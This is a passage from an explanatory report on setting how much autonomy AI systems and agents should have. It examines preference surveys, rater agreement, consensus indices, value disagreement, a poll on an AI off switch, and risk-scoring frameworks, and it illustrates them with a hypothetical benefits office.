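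Shao and colleagues nevertheless describe the answers as the levels that workers desire, and others have followed them. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes the scale as measuring preferred human involvement, and *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses it to measure the involvement that workers "would like to retain".

The difference affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that workers generally want more human agency than experts consider necessary. Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate the level of human involvement that was feasible with the AI of the time. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for the rest. But because workers were asked how much involvement was needed, their answers may only reflect a lower opinion of AI than the experts had. Workers who underrated AI might change their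 answer after seeing it do the task well, but those who wanted to keep the work for themselves might not.

### Desire, capability and expert agreement

Shao and colleagues combined the workers' wish for automation with the experts' ratings of whether AI could do the task, which gave four zones.

| Zone | Workers' desire for automation | AI's capability | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "green light" | High | High | 43.1% |
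| Automation "red light" | Low | High | 31.6% |
| R&D opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% |
| Low priority | Low | Low | 12.6% |

The two high-desire zones contain 55.8% of the tasks, but workers were positive about only 46.1%. The cut-off for high desire must therefore be lower than the cut-off for a positive attitude, and many tasks must be close to it.

A task's zone also depends on the experts, and at least two of them rated each task. Shao and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

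α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how much raters disagree about the same item, and Dₑ is how much they would disagree if all the ratings were shuffled randomly among the items. If the average squared difference is 1 between two ratings of the same task and 2 between two ratings picked at random, alpha is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance.

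Krippendorff's alpha for the experts' ratings was 0.539 for capability and 0.511 for the Human Agency Scale, so they disagreed about half as much as chance would predict. Both values are below the minimums Krippendorff recommended, which were 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. The zones may still give a rough picture of the whole economy, but they are weak evidence about any single task. They also describe the AI of early 2025, and experts today would probably rate far more tasks as within AI's ability.

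The workers' ratings are noisy too. After the researchers adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the variation in desire for automation. Each task had at most about eight ratings on average, so only about 30% of the variation between the tasks' averages would come from the tasks themselves. The rest would depend on which workers happened to rate them.

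As a check, Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis on 238 tasks with a clearer signal. The shares in the four zones hardly changed, and the tasks now accounted for about 40% of the variation. But they had picked these tasks partly because workers agreed about them, so that percentage was bound to rise. The problem is even worse in smaller surveys, such as *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), which collected 620 ratings of 171 tasks, fewer than four per task.

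### Finding the limit in people's own words

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft to describe in free text where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. The researchers placed each answer on Endsley and Kiris's five-level scale, using the highest level of autonomy the developer would tolerate. They assigned level 3, for example, to a developer who wanted AI to write code but insisted on approving it.

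The 448 developers gave 1,535 responses about particular tasks. In 74% of the responses, the developer would go no higher than level 3, where the AI's work takes effect only after a person approves it. In another 10%, the developer would let the AI go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and in 16% the developer accepted full automation. The median was level 3 for coding, testing and running systems, and level 2, where AI only makes suggestions, for design, planning, mentoring and communication.

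Three language models from different companies coded the answers by fixed rules, with disagreements settled by majority vote. Two researchers checked the answers of 67 developers, and agreement among the researchers and the models (alpha) was 0.93. This is much higher than the agreement among the WORKBank experts, but agreeing on what a text says is also easier than agreeing on what AI can do.

High agreement doesn't prove that a developer would have picked the same level from a list. Someone who wrote that AI should generate the tests may have taken approval for granted or may not have wanted it. The rules gave unclear answers a label between two levels, and the 74% figure counts them at the lower one. About 8% of responses had such a label, so even if all of them belonged one level higher, at least 66% would still be at or below the level where AI needs approval.

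### Why people draw the line in different places

The Microsoft developers accepted less AI autonomy for tasks they enjoyed and identified with. Those who had more experience with AI or were more comfortable with risk accepted more.

Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI go from giving advice to producing the work (odds ratio 0.82, where 1 would mean no difference). Feeling accountable had no clear effect on the overall level or on whether they would stop requiring approval. Developers were less willing to stop requiring approval for tasks they identified with (odds ratio 0.78) and more willing for demanding tasks (1.20).

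All the measured predictors together, including the type of task, accounted for only about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Adding a personal baseline for each developer raised the figure to 49%, so stable differences between developers that the survey hadn't measured accounted for about 42%. Some of these may be differences in how people write, since a developer who mentions approval in every answer will get a similar level each time. The remaining 51% of the variation was unexplained.

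A company therefore can't predict a developer's limit well from the task and a few attitudes, and a single setting based on the average would suit many developers badly. It could instead cap an agent's autonomy according to the risk of the work and let each developer choose a level below that cap.

### Delegation in everyday life

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) extended these questions beyond work. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey had 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life. Each participant saw one randomly chosen scenario from each area and said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

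| Area | Average (0 = none, 4 = the entire task) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

An average near the middle can hide strong disagreement. In personal finance, 18.7% of answers were "none" and 17.0% were "the entire amount", so a bank that automated half of every task would suit neither group.

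People wanted more automation if they trusted the AI, expected to save money or had used AI for the same task before. They wanted less if they feared their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked, in nearly the same words as WORKBank, how much collaboration would be needed. After the same adjustments, the answers had no measurable relationship with how much automation people wanted. This is good evidence that the two questions measure different things, although Wheeler and colleagues also call the answers "desired" collaboration.

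The participants who wanted any automation then described how the AI should do the task. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the important decisions. But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Microsoft's developers may only seem to care far more about control, because their survey asked what AI should not handle, which prompts people to state limits. Wheeler and colleagues asked only how the AI should do the work.

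### Making people choose

A person who rates both accuracy and human involvement as very important hasn't shown which matters more to them. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between pairs of hiring systems. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal, a human evaluation from the start or an independent bias audit.

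Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a system's chance of being chosen. Involving a person in the decision raised that chance by 27 percentage points, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points. The difference between these two effects is not statistically significant. An appeal added about 16 points and a bias audit about 7. These are averages over people who care about different things, so they don't show how many errors any one applicant would accept in return for a human decision.

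Human involvement added 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and 23.9 points when it wrongly rejected 30%. If applicants wanted a person only to catch mistakes, human involvement should have added more when the system made more of them. So people probably value it partly for other reasons, such as respect, though some may have doubted that a person would catch the errors.

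When participants rated the same systems, the features ranked in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.89), so the form of the answer made little difference here. But the choice was easier than a real one because participants couldn't reject both systems, and human involvement added no delay or cost. Participants also weren't told how carefully the person would read an application, so those who chose a human decision may have imagined a better reviewer than the testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

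### Comparing answers with behaviour

All these surveys ask about imagined situations. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) warns that stated preferences may not match the decisions people make during a task. One remedy is to compare people's answers with their behaviour, such as how often users let a coding agent run without approving each action.

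Shao and colleagues compared their survey with data on how people use Anthropic's chatbot. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the chatbot's use. The researchers see this as a sign of unmet demand, but it could also mean that few people work in those occupations, that employers don't allow the chatbot, or that it can't do the tasks. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know how much each person in those occupations uses AI and which AI tools they are allowed to use.

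Behaviour can also reflect mistaken beliefs. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two AI agents to make decisions for them. When one agent matched their preferences better, only 56% chose it, which is not significantly better than guessing. But 82% chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so most people acted on their beliefs about the agents, and those beliefs were often wrong. A company that looked only at which agent people used would learn little about which one served them better.

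### People the surveys miss

Choudhuri and colleagues emailed 8,000 developers and received 1,193 replies. They excluded 745 of these, including 412 in which the written answers had no real content. The remaining 448 respondents are 5.6% of those invited, and people who write thoughtful answers about AI may have stronger opinions than those who don't. The respondents also all work for a company that strongly promotes AI. Similarly, 54% of the participants in the everyday-life survey used language models at least daily, and 62% had a positive attitude to AI.

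A larger sample doesn't help if it leaves out the people the system decides about. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about using AI to decide welfare claims. The public generally accepted slightly less accurate decisions if they came faster, but people who claimed benefits were less willing to accept AI. Claimants are usually a minority, so an average over the whole population would mostly reflect the views of people the system doesn't decide about.

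Asking other people to imagine being claimants doesn't solve this. In an earlier version of the study, Dong (2024) reports that claimants could partly predict non-claimants' preferences, but non-claimants had no insight into claimants' preferences. Before automating its penalties, the Australian government would have needed to ask job seekers themselves and report their answers separately.

### Preferences that change with use

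In both the Microsoft survey and the everyday-life survey, people with more experience with AI accepted more autonomy. Experience may have made them more willing, or people who were already willing may have tried AI sooner. Choudhuri and colleagues expect the limits people set on AI to keep moving, possibly with the next model release.

People can become less willing to delegate decisions to AI as they are more exposed to it. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, ran the same survey of about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and again in mid-2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. It covered seven kinds of decision, including loans, hiring and medical diagnosis. Respondents chose to have only a human decide in 26% of answers, up from 18%, and to let AI decide alone in 6.7%, down from 7.9%. The two surveys questioned different people,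 so they show a change in public opinion but not who changed their mind or why.

These shifts create a problem for anyone who uses surveys to decide how much autonomy to give an AI system, because deploying the system changes the preferences being surveyed. Suppose the online shop surveys its employees, gives the refund agent more autonomy, and finds a year later that they would accept even more. The agent may have earned their trust, which would be a good reason to extend its authority. But employees may also have grown used to it, those who objected may have left, or those who remain may have forgotten how to assess a claim themselves, and none of these would be a good reason.

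The shop could partly separate these causes by giving the agent to half its teams, chosen at random, six months before the others. It would survey everyone at the start and again after six months, including anyone who had left. If acceptance rose only in the teams with the agent, using it was probably the cause. The shop could then test whether those employees could still spot a bad claim. These results would not show whether the shop should follow people's preferences from before or after they used the agent. People know more about the agent after using it, but they may find it harder to imagine working without it.

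Another remedy is a deliberative poll, in which a sample of the public learns about a subject and discusses it before giving opinions. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes one held in November 2025 with 503 people in India and the United States. Meta ran it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and companies including Microsoft and PayPal. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll on decision-making algorithms that the lab held a month earlier, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The lab compared the results with those of control groups, which helps to separate the effect of deliberation from other changes in opinion.

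Deliberation can correct false beliefs about what a system does, but the information people receive can also steer their answers. Companies that sell AI agents have an interest in what participants hear about the products, so an independent group should prepare the material. Participants are also no longer typical of the public after studying the subject. Their answers are evidence of what people might want if they knew more, and a regulator who follows them may face a public that wants something else.

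## Measuring agreement on values

Researchers can measure how much people agree on what a decision should achieve, instead of asking them how much autonomy an AI system should have. This level of agreement, called value consensus, can then guide whether a machine may make the decision.

### From agreement to delegation

If the people concerned agree on an AI system's aim, someone can write it down, and the rest is a technical job that a machine may do better than a person. If they disagree, whoever writes down the aim takes a side on the public's behalf, which is a political act. The argument for keeping such acts in human hands is that the losing side can question an elected official and vote against them next time.

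On welfare fraud, The Loop's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* points out that a government has to protect public money but also avoid scaring people away from support they need and treating the poor as permanent suspects. Data can inform the choice between these aims but can't rank them. Hertie School's *Let's talk about values* adds that a government can hardly ensure that an algorithm serves the right values without knowing what they are.

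*Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026), a paper on decisions in companies, argues that AI systems can search a wider range of solutions than people can. This helps when the goal is clear and measurable, such as finding the cheapest vendor, but AI systems struggle when nobody has defined a measurable goal. Human intuition can help to clarify the task when the goal is vague, such as improving workers' health.

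But people may dispute a goal even when it can be measured precisely. A company could tell an AI agent to cut sick leave by 10%, and its staff could object that this would make ill people come to work. A clear goal makes delegation possible, but the argument from consensus also depends on the claim that agreement on the goal makes delegation legitimate.

### Agreement on values and certainty of knowledge

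In 1995 the policy researchers Hisschemöller and Hoppe sorted policy problems by whether people agree on the values at stake and whether they have reliable knowledge of how to reach their goals. As Dijk, de Kraker and colleagues (2017) explain in *Sustainability assessment as problem structuring*, a problem is structured if people agree on both what to achieve and how to achieve it, and unstructured if they dispute both. Climate change is often the standard example of an unstructured problem, according to *Stakeholder participation in sustainability assessment of non-wicked problems*.

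Hisschemöller and Hoppe's typology is about public policy, so the advice on AI in this table is an inference from it.

| | Reliable knowledge | Uncertain or disputed knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed values** | Checking the arithmetic in tax returns: the AI can decide alone | Spotting a rare tumour in a scan: people test the AI and extend its authority as the evidence improves |
| **Disputed values** | Allocating donated organs: the AI predicts the results of each policy and people choose the policy | Deciding when to take a child from a family: the AI gathers information and people decide |

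A better AI system can move a decision from the right-hand column to the left, but not from the bottom row to the top. Even if a program predicted exactly how long each patient would live after a transplant, people could still disagree about whether the organ should go to the sickest patient, the one who would gain the most years or the one who had waited longest.

Values and knowledge are harder to separate than the table suggests. *The social and political construction of public policy problems* argues that hidden assumptions colour every fact people observe. Two officials may both know that a fraud detector is wrong in 20% of cases but disagree about whether it is reliable, because they disagree about how much a false accusation matters. *Heuristics for practitioners of policy design* (Hoppe, 2018) advises policymakers to treat every problem as unstructured at first, because a ready-made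 definition can lead them to solve the wrong problem.

### Values, rankings, verdicts and authority

People can agree about a decision in at least four ways. Take a program that selects welfare claims for a fraud investigation:

- They may share the same values, such as protecting public money and supporting people in need.
- They may rank those values in the same way, for example by agreeing on how many honest claimants the program may investigate in order to catch one cheat.
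- They may reach the same verdict in a particular case, such as that the agency should investigate someone who claims under two names.
- They may accept the same decision-maker, such as a tribunal, even if they would have decided the case differently themselves.

Sharing values is rarely enough to justify delegating a decision. In 2019 Jobin and colleagues compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found the guidelines converging on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but differing substantially over what the principles meant and how to apply them. An agency couldn't program a fraud detector from such a list, because it doesn't specify how much of one value to give up for another. A shared ranking of the values would be much more useful.

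In routine cases, agreement on what to do can replace a shared ranking of values. If people with very different principles would all pay a certain refund, the online shop can let its agent pay it. The agent will have less guidance for claims unlike any that people have agreed about.

Sometimes even one person can't give a ranking. Values are incommensurable if they have no common scale, as when a town must choose between saving an old church and building a clinic. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that AI agents can't identify such choices. Older algorithms can't either, but the problem matters more with AI agents because people tend to supervise them less directly and use them for a wider range of tasks. The paper suggests focusing on choices that agents don't have to make very often or very fast.

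### Finding agreement, constructing it or doing without it

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main challenge is to find principles for AI that people with many reasonable points of view can accept. Proving one moral theory true wouldn't be enough, because people would still disagree with it. Gabriel describes three ways to find such principles.

One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's best candidate, since they have justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. This kind of agreement already exists, so researchers can look for it by asking people.

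Another approach is to construct a hypothetical agreement using John Rawls's veil of ignorance. People imagine choosing principles for a society without knowing who they will be in it or what moral views they will hold. Gabriel thinks they would plausibly want AI to be safe and open to human control, with its benefits widely shared. Someone who could turn out to be a taxpayer or a welfare claimant would probably accept some fraud checks but insist on a quick way to correct mistakes. However, there is no actual agreement to measure, and people who try the thought experiment may arrive at the views they already held.

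The last is social choice, which combines different views into a collective decision. Gabriel considers voting and broad deliberation more promising than merging everyone's preferences mathematically. People then need to accept only the procedure, even if they still disagree about values.

People disagree strongly about income tax rates, but few object when software calculates what they owe, because a legislature has already fixed the rates. A machine can therefore apply a disputed ranking of values if a legitimate body has settled it in enough detail, which weakens the argument from consensus. In the Australian case, Parliament instead left part of the choice to officials. Anyone using consensus as a measure should also check whether someone with the authority to settle the ranking has done so.

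### Calculating agreement

An average does not show whether people agree. Suppose 100 people each choose the autonomy level, from 1 to 5, that they would allow a fraud detector. The average is 3 if they all choose level 3, but also if 50 choose level 1 and 50 choose level 5.

Tastle and Wierman devised an index that distinguishes these cases. Lin (2018), in *Numerical Analysis of Consensus Measures within Groups*, gives the formula:

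C = 1 + Σ pᵢ log₂(1 − |i − m| / (n − 1))

Here pᵢ is the share of people who choose level i, m is the average and n is the number of levels. The fraction is the distance between a level and the average, divided by the length of the scale.

If everyone chooses level 3, the distance is 0. Since log₂ 1 = 0, C is 1, which means complete agreement. If half choose level 1 and half choose level 5, everyone is two steps from the average on a scale four steps long, so the fraction is 0.5. Since log₂ 0.5 = −1,

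C = 1 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

If 20 people choose each level, C is about 0.43.

Like any average of autonomy levels, the index treats the steps between levels as equal. Lin notes that most consensus measures have the same problem. On Endsley and Kiris's scale, C is 0.81 whether people split evenly between levels 1 and 2 or between levels 3 and 4. But the first group disagrees only about whether the system may make suggestions, while the second disagrees about whether it may act without anyone's approval. If we count the step from 3 to 4 as three times as long as the others, C rises to 0.87 for the first group and falls to 0.58 for the second.

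*What polarizes citizens?*, a study of German survey answers, measures agreement with an index by van der Eijk that is 1 when everyone gives the same answer, 0 when answers are spread evenly and −1 when people split between the two extremes. The index makes it easier to tell scattered opinions from two opposing camps.

Lin compared five indices on 316,251 possible patterns of answers. They usually ranked the patterns similarly but sometimes gave completely conflicting results. If 98% of people choose level 1 and 2% choose level 5, the Tastle–Wierman index is 0.86. An index by Akiyama and colleagues is 0 for the same answers, because it compares their spread with the widest spread possible for that average. Whether the 2% represent a serious disagreement depends on who they are and what they stand to lose. Choosing between these indices therefore involves judging how much a small minority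 matters.

### Agreement on a ranking

When people rank values, a common agreement index compares the values two at a time. It averages, over all pairs, the gap between the share of people who prefer one value and the share who prefer the other. The index is 1 if everyone has the same ranking. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) shows that it is 0 both when views are scattered evenly and when people form two opposed camps.

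Suppose people rank public money, support for the needy and dignity. If they form two camps, with half ranking them in that order and half in reverse, people split evenly on every pair, so the index is 0. The index is also 0 if views are scattered, with all six possible orders equally common. But the two camps both rank support for the needy second, so a compromise might start there, whereas people with scattered views rank it first, second and third equally often.

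*Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) proves that pairwise comparisons can't show how divisive an option is. To measure divisiveness, a survey has to ask people to compare at least three options at once.

In *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026) measure how hard it would be to bring everyone to the same opinion. In the simplest version, the effort is the total distance people would have to move. In one example, 20 people are at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, 30 are at 0.8 and 50 are at 1. The effort is lowest if everyone meets at 0.8, where it is 20 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 26. The maximum for 100 people is 50, when half are at each end of the scale.

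Aranda and colleagues compared an adjusted version of the measure with sixty polarization researchers' ratings of fifteen invented patterns of opinion. It matched the ratings better than the van der Eijk and Tastle–Wierman measures. But the meeting point that takes the least total effort isn't necessarily fair. In the example, the 20 people at 0 would make 16 of the 26 units of effort. Aranda and colleagues also prove that when there are only two groups, the smaller one bears more of the effort.

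### Collecting opinions

A survey is the cheapest way to collect the answers for these calculations, but Hoppe warns that polls are easy to manipulate because whoever chooses the questions can take advantage of people who haven't really made up their minds.

A Delphi study puts the same questions to a panel in several rounds and usually shows members the group's answers between rounds. The researchers should decide beforehand what will count as consensus. *A Delphi study to explore and gain consensus*, about physiotherapists and pharmacists who prescribe medicines, set its criteria in advance and made them stricter between rounds. It required 60% agreement in the second round and 70% in the third, and reduced the allowed spread of the middle half of the ratings from two points to one. A hospital could use the same method to find out whether doctors and patients agree on how an AI system should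 rank urgent cases.

Panel members may converge because they heard good arguments or because they saw what most people think. In *Global health governance performance during Covid-19, what needs to be changed?*, participants said whether they agreed with the average score from the previous round, so the researchers measured consensus only by the spread of answers, not the average. But seeing the average may also have reduced the spread. A second panel that answered the same questions without seeing any results would help show how much of the agreement came from conformity.

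In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and ask them for recommendations. Deliberative polls, such as those on AI in late 2025, are similar but measure each participant's opinions. Online deliberation lets many more people exchange views. Hoppe considers internet forums only slightly better than polls, because the organisation making the policy starts and moderates the discussion. Hoppe has the same concern about mini-publics (small groups of citizens brought together to deliberate), and would rather have officials follow debates that others have started in the media, courts, science, business, religion and politics.

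Deliberation can be useful even if it doesn't end in agreement. *Restore politics in societal debates on new genomic techniques* argues that when the facts are uncertain and the moral stakes are high, people should first explore what the problem is rather than aim for one shared view. If an assembly on welfare fraud ended with two camps who agreed on the error rates but ranked dignity and public money differently, it would have identified how to weigh those two values as the choice its members shouldn't leave to a machine.

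### Judgements about ten uses of AI

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, surveyed 197 people about ten possible uses of AI. One hundred considered five jobs that AI could do, and 97 considered five uses in personal health. For each use they considered, participants said whether someone should develop it, how confident they were, why they thought so and what would change their minds.

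The table shows six of the uses. The third column gives the standard deviation of answers on a scale from −5 (a confident no) to 5 (a confident yes). The standard deviation would be about 5 if half the people answered −5 and half answered 5. The last column applies the Tastle–Wierman index to the yes-or-no answers.

| AI use | Said yes | Spread | Tastle–Wierman index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 2.16 | 0.63 |
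| IT support specialist | 83% | 3.08 | 0.34 |
| Medical adviser | 67% | 3.80 | 0.09 |
| Interviewer who decides eligibility for benefits | 58% | 3.96 | 0.02 |
| Lawyer | 52% | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 3.99 | 0.04 |

People disagreed most about AI doing certain jobs, though most of them accepted AI for IT support. An 83% majority produces an index of only 0.34, so the score means little by itself. It also isn't comparable with a score from a five-level scale, where answers can be close without being identical.

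The survey also shows that people can share a value and still reach different verdicts. Fairness came up in 66% of the explanations about the benefits interviewer, but participants split 58 to 42 over whether to develop it. One supporter thought it might be less biased than a person. Another participant set the condition that it be used for screening applications "but not for making decisions". A yes-or-no question about developing the system can't show how much authority people would give it.

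Mun and colleagues also used a language model to classify participants' reasons, after checking its accuracy on 100 answers. Cost-benefit reasoning means weighing an action's good and bad results, while rule-based reasoning means judging the action right or wrong in itself. Cost-benefit reasoning appeared in 93% of explanations about the nutrition planner and 91% of those about IT support, the two uses with the least disagreement. Rule-based reasoning was most common for the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%), the two uses with the least support.

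People may agree more easily when they reason in the same way, because they can compare estimates of the same benefits. But the evidence for this is only a pattern across ten uses, and agreement may lead to the similar reasoning instead. If a use has obvious benefits and few drawbacks, most people will approve of it and mention the benefits. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people either to list costs and benefits or to state their principles before judging a use, then comparing how much people within each group agree.

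### The off switch

In June 2026, an advocacy group polled 1,007 likely US voters. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. Agreement was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans.

Voters only had to agree or disagree, without considering an alternative. Other questions in the poll made them choose between two policies. In those, 57% chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was a data centre without any AI rules, but only 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative included safeguards. An apparent consensus can therefore depend heavily on what people are comparing, although these results don't show that support for an off switch would fall as far.

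The question also didn't specify how the switch would work. It might cut power to a data centre, withdraw customers' access to the model or block the specialised chips that run it. The 86% could include someone who wants AI to run the electricity grid on its own and someone who wants it only to give advice, since an off switch is compatible with both.

Pollsters could test whether voters' agreement that AI systems should have an off switch holds in particular cases. They could ask, for instance, whether a regulator may switch off a hospital's AI system after one fatal mistake while 200 patients depend on it, or whether a president may switch off a company's model a week before an election. If voters split on such cases, they agree that the switch should exist but not on when to use it. That limited agreement would still be useful, because a legislature could require developers to build the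 switch while it debated who should control it.

### False and incomplete agreement

Officials can also manufacture agreement by the way they define a problem. Dijk and colleagues explain that bureaucracies are under pressure to deliver and can't easily act on unstructured problems, so they have an interest in reducing disagreement. An agency might report that 90% of people support "accurate fraud detection" without having told them how many honest claimants it would investigate. Software can have a similar effect by making one way of handling a conflict between values look technically necessary. An agency can guard against this by letting critics of the system help write the questions, testing several wordings and publishing them all.

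Even sincere agreement can be mistaken. Many past societies broadly accepted serious injustices. Gabriel adds that people who live with poverty or discrimination may lower their expectations to avoid disappointment, so claimants who say they don't mind automatic penalties may have stopped hoping for anything better. Automation can make such a mistake last longer, because a program keeps applying the old rule when officials might have begun to question it. A legislature could reduce this risk by making the program's authority expire unless legislators vote to renew it.

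A high overall score can also hide a minority's objections. If 98% of the population accept automatic penalties and the 2% who would receive them object, the Tastle–Wierman index will be 0.86. Reporting the two groups' answers separately would reveal the objections.

Rights protect people more strongly, because they limit what others may do to a person, however many agree. If claimants have a right to a hearing before they lose their income, a 98% majority can't authorise a system that denies them that hearing. A regulator would therefore check whether a system violated anyone's rights before measuring how many people approved of it.

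One objection is that people disagree about rights too. Rights against violence have wide support but settle few decisions about AI, while rights to goods such as health care would settle more but have less support. The argument may also seem circular, since Gabriel bases the case for human rights partly on agreement. But agreement that many traditions have reached for different reasons can reasonably limit what a temporary majority does. Where people still disagree about a right, a court or legislature can settle the dispute, as a legislature does with tax rates.

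### Agreement that a person should decide

People may agree completely on values and still not want a machine to decide. For example, everyone might accept the aims of a criminal trial and still want a human judge to pass the sentence. Some of the people Mun and colleagues surveyed objected to AI in this way, including one who wrote that it wouldn't have human sympathy. If most people think a person should make a decision, their agreement on its aims is not a reason to delegate it to AI.

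Dorfman and Harel (2024) go further and argue that an AI algorithm's decisions can't count as decisions made in the public's name. They say that extensive use of AI in public institutions distances the public from decisions and undermines its authorship of them. The objection is most convincing where the law leaves room for judgement, as it did with the Australian cancellations. It is weaker for income tax, because the public's representatives have chosen the rates and the software only applies them.

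Human officials also decide contested cases, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a person should make the decision. The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022) compares algorithms with how government actually performs, which is often poorly. Early in 2022, the US tax agency estimated that it still had to process as many as 35 million returns from 2021. Officials can also be inconsistent. If two caseworkers rank dignity and public money differently, a claimant's income may depend on which of them handles the case. A program would apply one ranking to everyone, and critics could examine that ranking if the agency published it.

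But a program that applies one disputed ranking also lets the same side win every time. Officials can notice when a case doesn't fit the rule, and an appeal body can ask them to explain their decision. An agency could get the advantages of both by automating only the kinds of cases on which people agree. To find them, it could give the same hundred files to twenty officials and a group of claimants, and have each person decide every file alone. If nearly everyone reached the same verdict on a certain kind of file, the agency could consider automating those decisions. If the officials agreed with one another but the claimants didn't, the agency would need to find out why before it let a program copy the officials.

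## Combining the measures into a decision

An organisation's measures of cost, risk, preferences and agreement may conflict. For example, leaving a program unsupervised may cost little even though people disagree about what its goal should be. The organisation has to choose one level of autonomy. It can turn the measures into numbers and average them, or use some measures to limit autonomy and then use cost to choose among the levels allowed.

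### Three decisions in a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office wants to use a program for correcting addresses, approving claims and ending payments. The office can choose among three arrangements for each decision. Under human control (H), an official decides and the program only collects the documents. Under shared control (S), the program decides, but an official reviews the decision before it takes effect. Under machine control (M), the program decides alone.

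The office has tested the program and its reviewers, surveyed claimants about the errors they would accept, and asked officials and claimants to decide the same sample files. All the figures are invented.

| | Correcting an address | Approving a claim | Ending a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 decisions without review | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| Harm per error | $50 | $600 | $3,000 |
| Expected harm per decision | $0.20 | $12 | $15 |
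| Cost of a review | $2 | $6 | $18 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Errors per 1,000 that people accept | 12 | 30 | 4 |
| Agreement index | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The agreement index is the Tastle–Wierman index for yes-or-no verdicts on the files. An index of 0.9 means about 99% of people gave the same verdict, 0.6 means about 92%, and 0.1 means about 68%.

### A weighted score

The office could calculate a weighted average, as AURA does for an agent's actions, by scoring three things from 0 to 1, with a higher score for a stronger reason to involve an official:

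- Cost is qh / (qh + c), where qh is the harm that a review prevents and c is what the review costs. The score is 0.5 when a review just pays for itself.
- Risk is the program's errors divided by the sum of its errors and the errors people accept. The score is 0.5 when the two are equal.
- Disagreement is 1 minus the agreement index.

| | Correcting an address | Approving a claim | Ending a payment |
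|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Risk | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Disagreement | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total out of 100, with equal weights | 13 | 45 | 57 |

With AURA's sample cut-offs, the system approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and passes those above 60 to a person. If we treat these three bands as M, S and H, the program corrects addresses on its own, and an official reviews its decisions to approve claims and end payments.

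Satta Chiris and Mishra also describe alternatives to equal weights. A company can weight each kind of risk by how many contexts it applies to, or give 50% of the weight to general risks, 40% to risks of the field and 10% to risks specific to the action. With the 50/40/10 split, a danger specific to the action counts for very little. An action that scores 0.2 on every general and field risk, and the maximum of 1 on its own specific risk, gets a total of 28 out of 100, so the system would approve it automatically.

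Weights can also come from past data, but this doesn't make them neutral. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes a system that Austria's unemployment office introduced in 2018 to score people's chances of finding work. The system added up factors such as age, gender and education, using weights from historical records, and gave women lower chances than men. The weights reflected how employers had treated people, which is a poor guide to how a public office should treat them.

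### Ceilings first, then cost

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rejects averaging for serious risks. (This is not the ARC scheme for robots.) A company scores its agent 1, 2 or 3 on twelve dimensions, including how sensitive its data is, what it is authorized to do and whether anyone can undo its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three tiers, as does full autonomy. Without a 3, a single 2 puts it in the middle tier. The tier determines the controls, which range from documentation and audit logs to outside validation and possibly approval by the company's board.

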